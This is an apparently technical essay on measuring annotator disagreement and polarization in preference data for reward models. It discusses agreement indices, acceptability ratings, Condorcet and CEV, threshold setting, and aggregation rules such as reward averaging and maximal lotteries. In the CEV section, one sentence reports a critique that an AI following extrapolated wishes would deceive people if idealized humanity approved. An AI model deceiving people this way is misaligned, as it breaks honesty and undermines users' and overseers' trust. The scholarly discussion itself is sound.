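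Differences in polarization between datasets can also be sampling noise. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, developed statistical tests to check for this in data from 21 countries. For preference data, a developer can recalculate the indices on random subsets of the annotators. It is best to draw each subset without replacement, because an annotator drawn twice counts as two people in perfect agreement, which lowers the diversity index.

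A stronger check tests the groups on questions that weren't used to form them. An analyst can sort the annotators into two groups by their answers to half of the prompts, then see whether they also agree more within groups than between them on the other half. In the coin-toss example with 20 questions, with the best two groups, 59% of answers match the central pattern of the annotator's own group. On new questions, only 50% match. With real camps, most of the agreement above chance would remain, at least if the new prompts raise the same issues.

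Groups can also be stable without being camps. Suppose opinions are spread evenly along a line from one ranking to its exact reverse, with many responses in between. Any good method will cut the line near the middle every time, and which half someone falls in will help predict their answers to new questions. But people just on either side of the cut barely differ, and the polarization index is only about 0.25. In a histogram of how much closer each annotator is to one group's centre than to the other's, two camps produce two peaks with a gap between them, while a line of opinion produces a continuous spread.

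Finally, the groups should be stable over time. If the developer has repeated some questions after a week, as in the calibration design, the answers from each session should place most people in the same group. A small group whose rankings exactly reverse the majority's needs extra scrutiny, because an annotator who reads the scale upside down produces the same data as one who disagrees about everything. Pairs in which one response is obviously worse can identify annotators who misread the scale before the developer trains a separate reward model for them.

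## When several responses are acceptable

Two groups with opposite preferences are not necessarily in conflict, because each may find the other's favourite response perfectly acceptable. A forced choice can't show this. Suppose three of six annotators choose response a and the other three choose b. The majority margin is 0, and so is the agreement score. If the developer also asks whether each response is acceptable, the same choices could come with any of these answers:

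| Population | Accept a | Accept b | Agreement in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts both | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Everyone accepts a, and those who prefer b also accept b | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Everyone accepts only their favourite | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Nobody accepts either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows the average-margin score, calculated for each response instead of each pair, with "accept" and "reject" as the two sides. The score is 1 whether everyone accepts the responses or everyone rejects them, so a developer should always report the acceptance rate too.

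The second row corresponds to an example from Halpern and colleagues. One response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have an average value of 2, and a vote between them ties. But if people accept anything worth at least 2 to them, everyone accepts the first response and only half accept the second.

### Agreement indices for yes/no ratings

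The simplest measure is the share of responses that annotators unanimously accept or unanimously reject. Alcantud, de Andrés Calle and Cascón (2013), in *On measures of cohesiveness under dichotomous opinions*, derive it from two conditions. A single response must score 1 if everyone agrees about it and 0 otherwise, and a set's score must be the average of its parts' scores, weighted by their size. They also propose a variant that ignores responses nobody accepts. Both versions suit safety questions, where one objection may matter, but in a large group a single careless answer per response reduces them to 0.

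Faliszewski and colleagues propose indices that change more gradually. Let p(y) be the share of annotators who accept response y, and let s be the average of p(y) over all responses.

- **Average margin per response** is the mean of |2p(y) − 1|, the score in the table above.
- **Distance to a central vote** compares each annotator with the majority's verdict on every response. Agreement is 1 − d / min(A, R), where d is the average number of responses on which an annotator departs from those verdicts, and A and R are the average numbers of responses an annotator accepts and rejects.
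- **Pairwise distance** is 1 minus the mean of p(y)(1 − p(y)), divided by s(1 − s). It compares how often two annotators differ with how often they would differ if every response had the same acceptance rate.
- **Correlation** codes each annotator's ratings as a list of ones and zeros and averages the Pearson correlation between lists. If all annotators accept the same number of responses, it equals the pairwise-distance index.

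Any of these can be the basis for a polarization or diversity index. To measure polarization, an analyst divides the annotators into the two groups with the highest average internal agreement, then subtracts the whole population's agreement from that average. To measure diversity, the analyst finds the best division into one, two, three, four and five groups, averages the agreement within groups over the five divisions, and subtracts the result from 1.

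Suppose half of the annotators accept one half of the responses, and the other half accept the rest. The average correlation is 0 in the whole population and 1 within each group, so polarization is 1. Agreement within groups is 0 when all annotators are treated as one group, and 1 when they are split into two, three, four or five groups. The average is 0.8, so diversity is 0.2. The approximate method that Faliszewski and colleagues used to find the groups gives 0.25 instead.

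### Why the acceptance rate should not drive the index

Some people approve of more responses than others, and annotators asked for "acceptable" responses will approve more than those asked for "excellent" ones. If everyone accepts the same 10% of responses, they agree as completely as if everyone accepted the same 50%. If annotators rate at random, they have no shared standard, however often they approve. An index that changes with the acceptance rate alone could therefore show a change in agreement when only the wording of the question has changed.

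Faliszewski and colleagues test for this by simulation. They start with a central vote that accepts a share p of the responses. Each simulated annotator copies each of its verdicts with probability 1 − φ, and otherwise accepts the response with probability p. The noise level φ determines how far annotators share a standard, and p determines how often they accept a response. An index passes if it stays roughly constant as p changes with φ fixed. They used 60 annotators and 60 responses, varied p from 0.1 to 0.9 and φ from 0 to 1, and averaged ten simulations for each combination.

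The average margin and the distance to a central vote fail, while pairwise distance and correlation pass. Results for some simple patterns, also with 60 annotators and 60 responses, illustrate the failures. The last two columns use the correlation index.

| Pattern | Average margin | Central vote | Correlation | Diversity | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts the same responses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
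| Two parties with opposite ratings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Four parties, each accepting its own quarter | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Each annotator accepts one different response | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Random ratings, 50% accepted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Random ratings, 25% accepted | 0.49 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Same order of responses, different thresholds | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

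The average margin is 0 for two parties but 0.97 when no two annotators accept the same response. In the second case, 59 of the 60 annotators reject each response, and the average margin counts those shared rejections as agreement. It also rises from 0.10 to 0.49 when random raters become stricter.

Whether people who reject the same option agree about it depends on what they were asked. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on local projects and can often approve only a few, so leaving one out doesn't mean they oppose it. But an annotator who marks a response as unacceptable has judged it, so annotators who reject the same response do agree about it.

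Removing the effect of the acceptance rate also has a drawback, because an index can then be 0 even when nearly everyone accepts every response. For example, if each of the 60 annotators rejects a single response, and each rejects a different one, then correlation, pairwise distance and the central-vote index are all 0. The pairwise-distance index is Fleiss' kappa with each annotator also compared with themselves, so like kappa it can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. Correlation shows whether annotators agree about which responses are better than others, but a developer who wants to know whether nearly everyone finds a response acceptable should look at its acceptance rate.

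The index needs two adjustments for typical preference data. First, as with the squared-margin score, the developer should compare each annotator only with other annotators. Including self-comparisons would give three annotators who rate independently an average correlation of about 0.33. Second, it is better to correlate annotators' ratings over many shared prompts than within one, because the index sets the correlation to 1 whenever either annotator in a pair accepts or rejects everything. That is rare with 60 responses, but someone who accepts each response with a probability of 65% will accept or reject all of a set of three 32% of the time.

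Faliszewski and colleagues recommend using the three correlation-based indices together, because their sum was the most consistently close to 1, which suggests they capture different features. Most of the real data they examined had low polarization and more diversity than agreement. Polarization was particularly low on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's comments, and relatively high in surveys from French presidential elections. None of the data were ratings of model responses.

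### Acceptability ratings in Malaysia

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) did collect such ratings in *Hidden Consensus*. They illustrate their argument with a hypothetical example about when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A reward model trained to prefer the more popular answer would suppress the other, even if people accept both.

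For the study, the researchers drew topics from Malaysian online discussions and wrote prompts about subjects such as language, religion, work and government. Three language models each answered every prompt. Twenty participants from several ethnic groups marked responses as acceptable or not and gave a short reason each time. They could accept any number of responses, including none. After filtering, the data contained 107 prompts with three participants each, which gives 321 sets of three ratings, or 963 ratings in total.

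For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Chua and colleagues call the additional responses "hidden consensus", because a method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard them. They conclude that such methods identify the most popular response but do not measure how many responses have broad support.

### What chance alone would produce

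The 79% figure needs a baseline, because people who accept most responses will often accept the same ones by coincidence.

1. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 64.9%.
2. Suppose every rating is an independent draw with that probability. The chance that at least two of three participants accept a given response is 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ = 0.717.
3. The chance that at least two of the three responses to a prompt reach this majority is 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ = 0.805.

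Independent ratings would therefore produce about 86 such prompts, and the study found 85. The next table also shows the opposite case, in which the three participants always agree but the overall acceptance rate is the same.

| Number of prompts with | Study | Independent ratings | Complete agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more majority-accepted responses | 85 | 86 | 77 |
| Exactly one | 21 | 18 | 26 |
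| None | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Two or more unanimously accepted responses | 23 | 20 | 77 |

The headline number barely depends on whether participants agree. It would be 80% if their ratings were unrelated and 72% if they were identical, so it mostly reflects how often participants accepted responses. The number of prompts with several unanimously accepted responses depends far more on agreement, and the observed count of 23 is close to what unrelated ratings would give.

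When Chua and colleagues kept only the most accepted response to each prompt, response A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although all three had majority support about equally often. A's apparent dominance probably comes from how the researchers broke ties. Responses tied for most accepted on 44 prompts, and B received more acceptances overall than A (220 against 212). If ratings are independent at each response's own acceptance rate, and ties go to A before B and to B before C, the expected numbers of wins are 58, 35 and 14, close to the actual results.

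Chua and colleagues checked whether participants were accepting responses indiscriminately. For each participant, between 71% and 100% of the responses they accepted also had majority support, and this rate was no lower for people who accepted more responses. But a participant's own vote counts towards the majority, so only one of the other two participants has to agree. If ratings were independent, at least one of them would agree 1 − 0.351² = 88% of the time, so a high rate is not evidence of shared judgment.

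The study still supports the more modest conclusion that participants often accepted more than one response. They did so in 225 of 321 cases (70%), and a forced choice would have hidden this each time. Their written reasons suggest that they thought through at least some of these ratings. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Independent ratings need not be careless, because people who sincerely apply unrelated standards would produce the same counts.

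The data don't establish that the additional responses have consensus support or reflect shared cultural perspectives. Chua and colleagues assigned prompts without regard to participants' backgrounds and did not use background to predict ratings. They suggest that 79% is probably a lower bound, since some prompts about a region or ethnic group may have gone to people outside it. A better test would give each prompt to several people from each group and check whether people agree on which responses are acceptable more often within groups than across them.

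### When to collect ratings, comparisons or both

Acceptability ratings can replace comparisons when the developer wants to enforce a minimum standard, such as that a refusal be reasonable, or to find any response that nearly everyone can accept. They also require fewer judgments when there are many responses. For eight responses, each annotator gives 8 ratings, but would need to make 28 comparisons to cover every pair.

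Ratings are less useful for choosing among good responses. In the Malaysian study, participants accepted all three responses in 85 cases, so their ratings don't show which one they liked best. Finer scales may not solve this. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when language models rated responses one at a time, the scores clustered near the top of the scale and were often tied. People may use a scale better than these models did, but a developer should check this before replacing comparisons with ratings.

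People also have different thresholds for what is acceptable. In the last row of the table of patterns, all annotators would rank the responses in the same order, but some accept only the best few and others accept nearly all. Comparisons would show complete agreement, while the correlation between ratings is only 0.50. This is the reverse of the opening example, where the ratings agreed and the comparisons did not.

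For training a reward model, it is best to collect both comparisons and yes/no ratings. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no method using only comparisons can reliably identify the model people would most prefer. Comparisons can't show, for example, whether fixing a factual error on one prompt matters more than improving the style on another. Whitfill and Slocum instead collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better responses. A yes/no rating is much cruder, but it can at least separate an error that makes a response unacceptable from a flaw people would tolerate.

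The yes/no question can also force a choice, if someone thinks a response is acceptable on one reading of the instructions and unacceptable on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, prove that the number of people who consider both answers reasonable can't be calculated from such ratings, even if nobody makes mistakes. In a dataset of online comments, the estimated share of toxic comments doubled when they assumed that 5% of the people who had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have considered "toxic" a reasonable answer. They recommend adding a "maybe" option or letting people select every answer they find reasonable.

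A developer with a limited budget could add these questions only to the calibration subset, where ten people judge each pair. If the ten split evenly over which response is better but nearly all accept both, the developer has little reason to pay for more comparisons of that pair, and the model could offer either response. If each response is unacceptable to half of them, the split is a real conflict that a single reward model would not show.

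## What a lack of agreement does and does not show

Even a firm, well-measured conflict between annotators does not show that a question has no right answer, because some of them may be wrong. Concluding that there is no right answer requires a further assumption about what their choices represent, and the same agreement score can have opposite implications depending on that assumption. On the *evidence reading*, choices are clues to a right answer, and disagreement means that someone has made a mistake. On the *claims reading*, choices are claims on how the model should behave, and disagreement is a conflict to settle fairly.

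### Choices as evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 applies when people's answers are treated as evidence of which answer is correct. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each person independently picks it with the same probability, which is above one half. As a group with an odd number of people grows, the chance that its majority is right rises toward certainty. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

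The squared-margin score of that population is only 0.04, which looks like almost complete disagreement. But even when the score is low, there can be a clear target if people's errors are independent. Bradley-Terry training implicitly relies on this interpretation.

The theorem assumes that a right answer exists, so it can't show that one does. Its independence condition often fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence or ways of thinking.

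For example, suppose people are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions. On the other fifth, a popular myth misleads them, and they are right only 20% of the time. Their average accuracy is 60%, but even with very many voters, the majority is right on only 80% of the questions. The squared-margin score is 0.36 on the questions with a myth and 0.16 on the rest, so a developer who kept only the questions with the most agreement would keep only those the majority gets wrong.

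Adding knowledgeable annotators helps more than adding ones who believe the same myth. If errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five people who are each right 60% of the time. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) mentions this kind of weighted voting as a possible reason to give up anonymity.

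### Choices as claims

On the claims reading, a person's choice matters because the model's behaviour affects them, however well informed they are. A 60–40 split leaves 40% of people without what they want, and asking more people would not change that. Weighting experts more heavily also needs a different justification, because knowing more about poetry doesn't give someone a greater claim to the kind of poem they like.

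The right reading depends on the prompt, and Conitzer and colleagues use both. They expect input from diverse people to make models more accurate on factual questions and to make the system fairer and more widely accepted.

| Prompt | Is there a right answer? | Response to a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| "Do people use only 10% of their brains?" | Yes | Check the research, whatever the majority chose |
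| "Write a birthday poem for my sister" | Not about whether it should rhyme | Ask the user, or vary the style |
| "Is it wrong to eat meat?" | Philosophers disagree | Correct factual errors, then handle the remaining conflict fairly |

Kraus and Kroll use a scale of tasks that runs from counting words, through classifying ambiguous images, to identifying sexist language. They treat disagreement about word counts as noise and disagreement about sexist language as information worth keeping. The scale ranks tasks by how much people draw on their own beliefs and experiences, which is not quite the same as whether a right answer exists. For example, people may draw on deep religious beliefs when asked the age of the Earth, but the question has a correct answer.

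A single comparison can also mix questions of accuracy with questions of preference. Two responses about eating meat might differ in their facts, tone and moral conclusion. If the developer asks separately which response is more accurate and which one people prefer, they can handle disagreement on each question appropriately.

Measures of disagreement can't show which of the readings is correct. Someone who believes a myth will repeat it a week later, which adds to persistent disagreement just as unusual taste does. Someone who keeps changing their mind between two poems looks like a noisy judge, even though there may be no right choice between them.

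### Why agreement is not the standard of truth

The best argument against treating consensus as the standard is that everyone can be wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that we can't work out what an AI system ought to do just by studying what people do or believe. Many serious injustices seemed acceptable at the time. People may also want to harm others, or ask for too little because they have adapted to deprivation. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats human preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not as the final standard for it.

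If there are moral truths, neither agreement nor disagreement among annotators settles what they are. Agreement is especially weak evidence if the annotators come from a narrow pool, because they are likely to share blind spots.

Some rules may also be binding without consensus. Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against the group and that resist aggregation. If nine people want a model to reveal a tenth person's home address, the majority does not settle whether it should. If annotators are evenly split on whether a model should give instructions for making a weapon, that is no reason for the model to give them half of the time.

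In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), Ghafouri and colleagues propose a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that applies regardless of what people want. They argue that almost any set of goals depends on these conditions, and they leave room for different values above the minimum. The argument is stronger for accuracy than for honesty. Honesty's usefulness for most goals doesn't show that lying out of kindness is always wrong, so some people could reasonably dispute where to set the minimum.

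### Why a developer still needs a fair procedure

A moral truth is of little use to a developer who can't show others what it is. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that moral philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists would not all agree on any list of values, and that many of the rival positions could each form a coherent list. The difficulty may therefore be that there are several coherent targets and no agreed way to choose between them.

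Gabriel argues that this problem would remain even if someone discovered the true moral theory, because evidence and reason would not persuade everyone. Building powerful AI around that theory would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He therefore describes alignment as "political not metaphysical", and looks for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair. He considers three ways to find them:

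- **Overlapping consensus.** People endorse the same principles for different reasons, as many do with human rights.
- **A veil of ignorance.** People ask what rules they would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society.
- **Social choice.** People combine their views through voting, discussion or another method of aggregation.

Apparent consensus can depend on how abstract the question is. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially on what those principles meant and how to apply them. Nearly everyone might agree that a model should be fair, yet split evenly over which of two responses is fairer. A high agreement score for written principles therefore does not show that people agree about responses.

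Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that when people reasonably disagree about morality, RLHF gives too little reason to think that the model's controversial answers are right and too little political legitimacy to impose them. This criticism applies to the usual annotator pool, since developers rarely choose annotators for moral expertise and the public has not chosen them as representatives.

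Robinson argues in *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* that there is no neutral way to decide whether to seek the truth or a fair political solution. Supporters of either can appeal to procedural justice, closeness to moral truth, or safety. The choice is therefore between the moral risk of imposing a mistaken view, if we seek the truth, and that of giving a harmful view too much influence, if we seek a fair solution.

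### Would people agree after reflection?

Yudkowsky (2004) proposes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. Under this proposal, people's present disagreement is only a starting point. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

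Under those conditions, people who now disagree might converge. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, as long as those wishes are predictable and consistent and face no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%.

Yudkowsky also considers what to do if people's wishes don't converge. He says the AI should leave options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, and should need more agreement to bring about a specific outcome than to prevent one. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail "visibly and safely". Later in the same text, he downgrades the rules about how much agreement is needed to optional additions, because they might make it too hard to improve the process.

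Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example of partial agreement. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the first outcome and leave pizza toppings alone. Disagreement therefore doesn't show that there is no target, because a target can cover some questions and leave others open.

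Critics doubt that reflection would resolve moral disputes. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that CEV suggests all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our best selves would reject. This overstates what CEV assumes. In a passage quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky explains that extrapolated wishes need not be coherent and that the AI should act only on the parts that are. The objection still matters because there may be few such parts, which would limit what CEV can achieve.

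*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) questions the assumption that idealized wishes reflect human values more accurately than the messy preferences people express now. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also avoids assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

People also disagree about whether any rule should override extrapolated wishes. Ghafouri and colleagues object that an AI following CEV would deceive people if idealized humanity approved of it. Yudkowsky conceded that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, but he refused to build in a list of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. He suggested a "Last Judge" as a possible safeguard, who could stop the process but not change its result.

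Nobody can extrapolate annotators' wishes in this way, but a developer can test a small part of the idea. Annotators could answer a question, read reliable sources and the best opposing arguments, and privately answer again a week later. A control group would also answer twice, a week apart, but without reading the material. If disagreement falls more among the annotators who read the material, some of their original disagreement probably came from missing information, though one-sided material could produce the same result.

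Conitzer and colleagues warn that attempts to recover people's "true" values could discard useful information or let someone deliberately remove inconvenient feedback. The developer should therefore keep and publish the original answers alongside the later ones.

### Setting a threshold openly

No agreement score has a natural cut-off below which there is no target to align a model to. Suppose that training a model towards the majority's preference, rather than leaving the question open, benefits each person in the majority by b and harms each person in the minority by c. If a developer simply adds up these gains and losses, following the majority is worthwhile when its share is greater than c/(b + c).

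| Loss to one person in the minority, compared with the gain to one in the majority | Majority needed | Squared-margin score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 |
| 4 times as large | 80% | 0.36 |
| 19 times as large | 95% | 0.81 |

The developer can't infer the ratio of c to b from people's choices between responses. Even if they could measure it, adding up gains and losses is a moral choice, and someone who believes in rights might reject it for some prompts. A threshold for "too little agreement" is therefore a value judgement, as is the choice of weights in an agreement score. For factual questions, the threshold should apply to the probability that an answer is right, not to the share of people who chose it.

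Yudkowsky's distinction between causing and preventing outcomes suggests using two thresholds. To use illustrative numbers, a developer might require 80% support to make a controversial response the default, but stop the model from volunteering it if 20% of people have a serious objection. However, a low threshold for objections lets a minority block information that others need.

Different people could reasonably set the thresholds for different kinds of questions. Subject experts are well placed to set standards of evidence for factual questions, and the developer can decide how much agreement it needs about formatting. Legislatures and courts already set some limits that protect rights.

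In moral disputes, the people affected have a stronger claim to decide. Conitzer and colleagues suggest convening representative citizens' assemblies, relying on elected representatives, or letting people delegate their say to someone they trust. Gabriel discusses a similar division of authority, in which an AI system's fundamental goals need stronger public endorsement than its lower-level rules.

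People may also disagree about who should decide, and no procedure fully escapes that problem. The Arbital article offers a partial remedy. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on the experimental method, and it is easier to agree on a method before anyone knows the result. Developers should likewise fix their thresholds before analysing the labels, and publish:

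- which prompts they treat as questions of fact, taste or morality, and why;
- the score and threshold for each type, with the allowance for sampling error;
- the rules that apply whatever annotators prefer;
- what the model does when agreement falls below the threshold;
- who set the threshold, and how many prompts would change category under a stricter or looser one.

The people who set the thresholds should also schedule a review of them and give others a way to challenge them. Gabriel asks that any procedure for choosing principles allow for widespread moral error, and the people setting the thresholds could make such errors as easily as the annotators.

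## Choosing one policy for people who disagree

A developer who serves everyone with one model must turn these measurements into a single policy. The right rule for doing this depends on why people disagree, and someone can reasonably object to any rule.

### When annotators mostly agree

If nearly everyone ranks the responses the same way, the Borda rule, majority rule and the average reward usually pick the same response, so ordinary reward modelling is defensible. The trained reward model still needs checking, because a linear model, which scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, can reverse a unanimous preference.

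In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training and other methods that minimize a convex penalty can reverse a preference everyone shares. In their example, two groups have almost opposite rankings of six responses. The groups agree on the order of only one pair, a response and a near-copy of it, and the fitted model reverses that order.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the reversal to a limit on how much weight a model can give its features. Suppose a model has two features, and the squares of their weights must add up to 1. An annotator's own score gives the first feature a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 1.

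| Response | First feature | Second feature | Annotator's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.09 |

Weights of about 0.998 and 0.055 minimize the Bradley-Terry penalty, but they rank c below b although the annotator prefers c. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature, so weight on that feature reduces the penalty most. Responses b and c have such similar features that no permitted weights can separate them by much, so ranking them correctly reduces the penalty very little.

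Disagreement among annotators limits the size of the weights, even if nobody imposes a limit. If annotators agreed on every pair, and some weights reproduced their ranking, larger weights would keep reducing the penalty until the model ranked everything correctly. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap incurs a large penalty from those who preferred the lower-scored option. The weights therefore stay small, and the disputed comparisons largely determine how the model divides them. This puts a unanimous preference most at risk in a dataset where people disagree about other things.

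More flexible models don't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. But their polynomial example uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The theorems show that no fixed size guarantees unanimity, but not that large reward models often fail. They also assume fixed features, whereas developers often train the features with the rest of the reward model.

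Better data can guarantee unanimity in some cases. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for linear rewards when the comparisons have equal length and cover all directions in feature space evenly, and at least two annotators differ. A developer can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but even coverage may require reweighting or new comparisons. Even with such data, the model can contradict a consistent majority ranking. They doubt that this is always a defect, because a model that always followed the majority would switch completely from one group's preferences to another's when the second group's share passed 50%.

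Reversals also occur with real preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing political questions. Five people ranked four statements on each question. On samples of 500 questions, a linear Bradley-Terry model reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. The percentages imply that the model reversed about 17 of roughly 760 unanimous preferences.

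A linear model can't produce every ranking. If three responses lie on a line in feature space, for example, it can't put the middle one first. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a separate correction to each response's score, and find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and the majority preferences that remain after breaking any cycles. The corrections don't extend to new responses, so a second version also penalizes errors in the linear part. In that version, the linear part reversed only 0.44% of unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the other majority preferences.

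They counted reversals on the same preferences they had fitted, so the improvement may be smaller on new responses. With five voters, many of the majorities may also be three to two, and a rule based on average win rates need not match every one of them.

A developer can check a trained reward model by counting how often it prefers the response that annotators unanimously rejected, using held-out pairs judged by at least ten annotators each. Another good test is to insert an obvious error into a sound response and compare the scores of the two versions.

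The policy has to be checked separately, because a correct reward model doesn't guarantee that the policy will respect unanimous preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines unanimity for policies as producing y at least as often as z whenever everyone ranks y above z. If the model wrote z ten times as often as y before training, and y's reward is 0.5 higher, training with β = 1 still leaves z about six times as common as y.

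### Averaging rewards across people

When annotators have lasting differences, a developer can use a separate reward function for each person and train the policy on the average of those functions. A strong enough objection from 10% of people can then outweigh a slight preference among the other 90%, which did not happen under the Borda rule in the earlier example of an offensive response.

Shirali and colleagues give a theoretical reason to use the average. Choices reveal only the differences between a person's rewards, so adding 5 to all of that person's rewards would not change any of their choices, and it should not change the combined ranking of responses either. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages meet this requirement. The last two columns of the next table show what happens when all of Ben's rewards rise by 5.

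| | y | z | y, after the rise | z, after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's reward | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben's reward | 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Lowest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Product | 3 | 0 | 8 | 15 |

Maximizing the average selects y both times. Maximizing the lowest reward or the product selects y the first time and z the second, although neither person has changed their mind. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) develops training methods for all three objectives and describes equal weighting of the parties as a normative choice. Anyone who wants to maximize the lowest reward or the product must first justify a zero point for each person, such as the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

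The average avoids that problem, but it still needs a common unit for people's rewards. The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference only from how consistently a person chooses. An annotator who answers carelessly therefore appears to have weaker preferences, and the average gives more influence to people who answer carefully, even if everyone's rewards are weighted equally.

Anonymous choices can't identify the response with the highest average reward, but Shirali and colleagues describe what richer data make possible:

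- **Two choices linked to the same person** allow an approximate correction. If the average reward gap is d and its variance across people is V, the share who prefer the better response is roughly σ(d) + ½σ″(d)V, where σ″ is the second derivative of the Bradley-Terry curve. With d = 1 and V = 1, this is 69% instead of 73%. Ordinary training would read 69% as a gap of only 0.78, and the correction undoes most of this error.
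- **Known groups of annotators** allow a separate reward model for each group. The developer averages the groups' scores, relabels the dataset with the result, and trains one policy on it. Shirali and colleagues suggest this may be the more practical approach where the groups' rewards can be learned, although it adds training and storage costs.

The average reward also doesn't depend on which alternatives the developer sampled. Shirali and colleagues tested the Borda rule on 1,519 questions from Pew surveys and found that changing the sampled alternatives could change the ranking on 20% of the questions and the top answer on 9%. Since the ranking was stable on most questions, the extra data would be most useful on prompts where people differ sharply.

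### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

No ranking can satisfy every majority in a cycle, but a random choice between the responses can treat them evenly. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that does at least as well as any other distribution in an average majority comparison. If p(y) is the probability of y and m(y, z) is the majority margin of y over z, the lottery must satisfy

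Σ_y Σ_z p(y) q(z) m(y, z) ≥ 0

for every alternative distribution q.

A maximal lottery is the solution to a zero-sum game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The player whose response the majority prefers wins the majority margin, and the opponent loses the same amount. A player who chooses by maximal lottery doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

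In CYCLE, the lottery gives each response a probability of 1/3. If a player instead chose a with probability 1/2 and b and c with probability 1/4 each, the opponent could always play c, which beats a, and the player would lose 1/12 per round on average.

When majorities are uneven, the response with the largest win can get a low probability. Suppose a beats b by 0.6, b beats c by 0.2, and c beats a by 0.2. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so c gets 60% and a gets only 20%. If the lottery chose a more often, an opponent could beat it by playing c.

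Nash learning from human feedback applies the same game to whole policies. It uses a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how many people would prefer each. During training, the language model competes against opponents derived from versions of itself. When the list of responses is fixed and there is no penalty for drifting from the old model, the solution is a maximal lottery. The next table compares it with Bradley-Terry training at β = 10, assuming the old model wrote all three responses equally often.

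| Profile | Bradley-Terry training | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| ONE DISSENTER | a: over 99.9% | a: 100% |
| TWO DISSENTERS | a: 99% | a: 100% |
| CYCLE | 1/3 each, as in the old model | 1/3 each |
| TWO CAMPS | 1/3 each, as in the old model | Any probabilities |
| ALL ORDERS | 1/3 each, as in the old model | Any probabilities |

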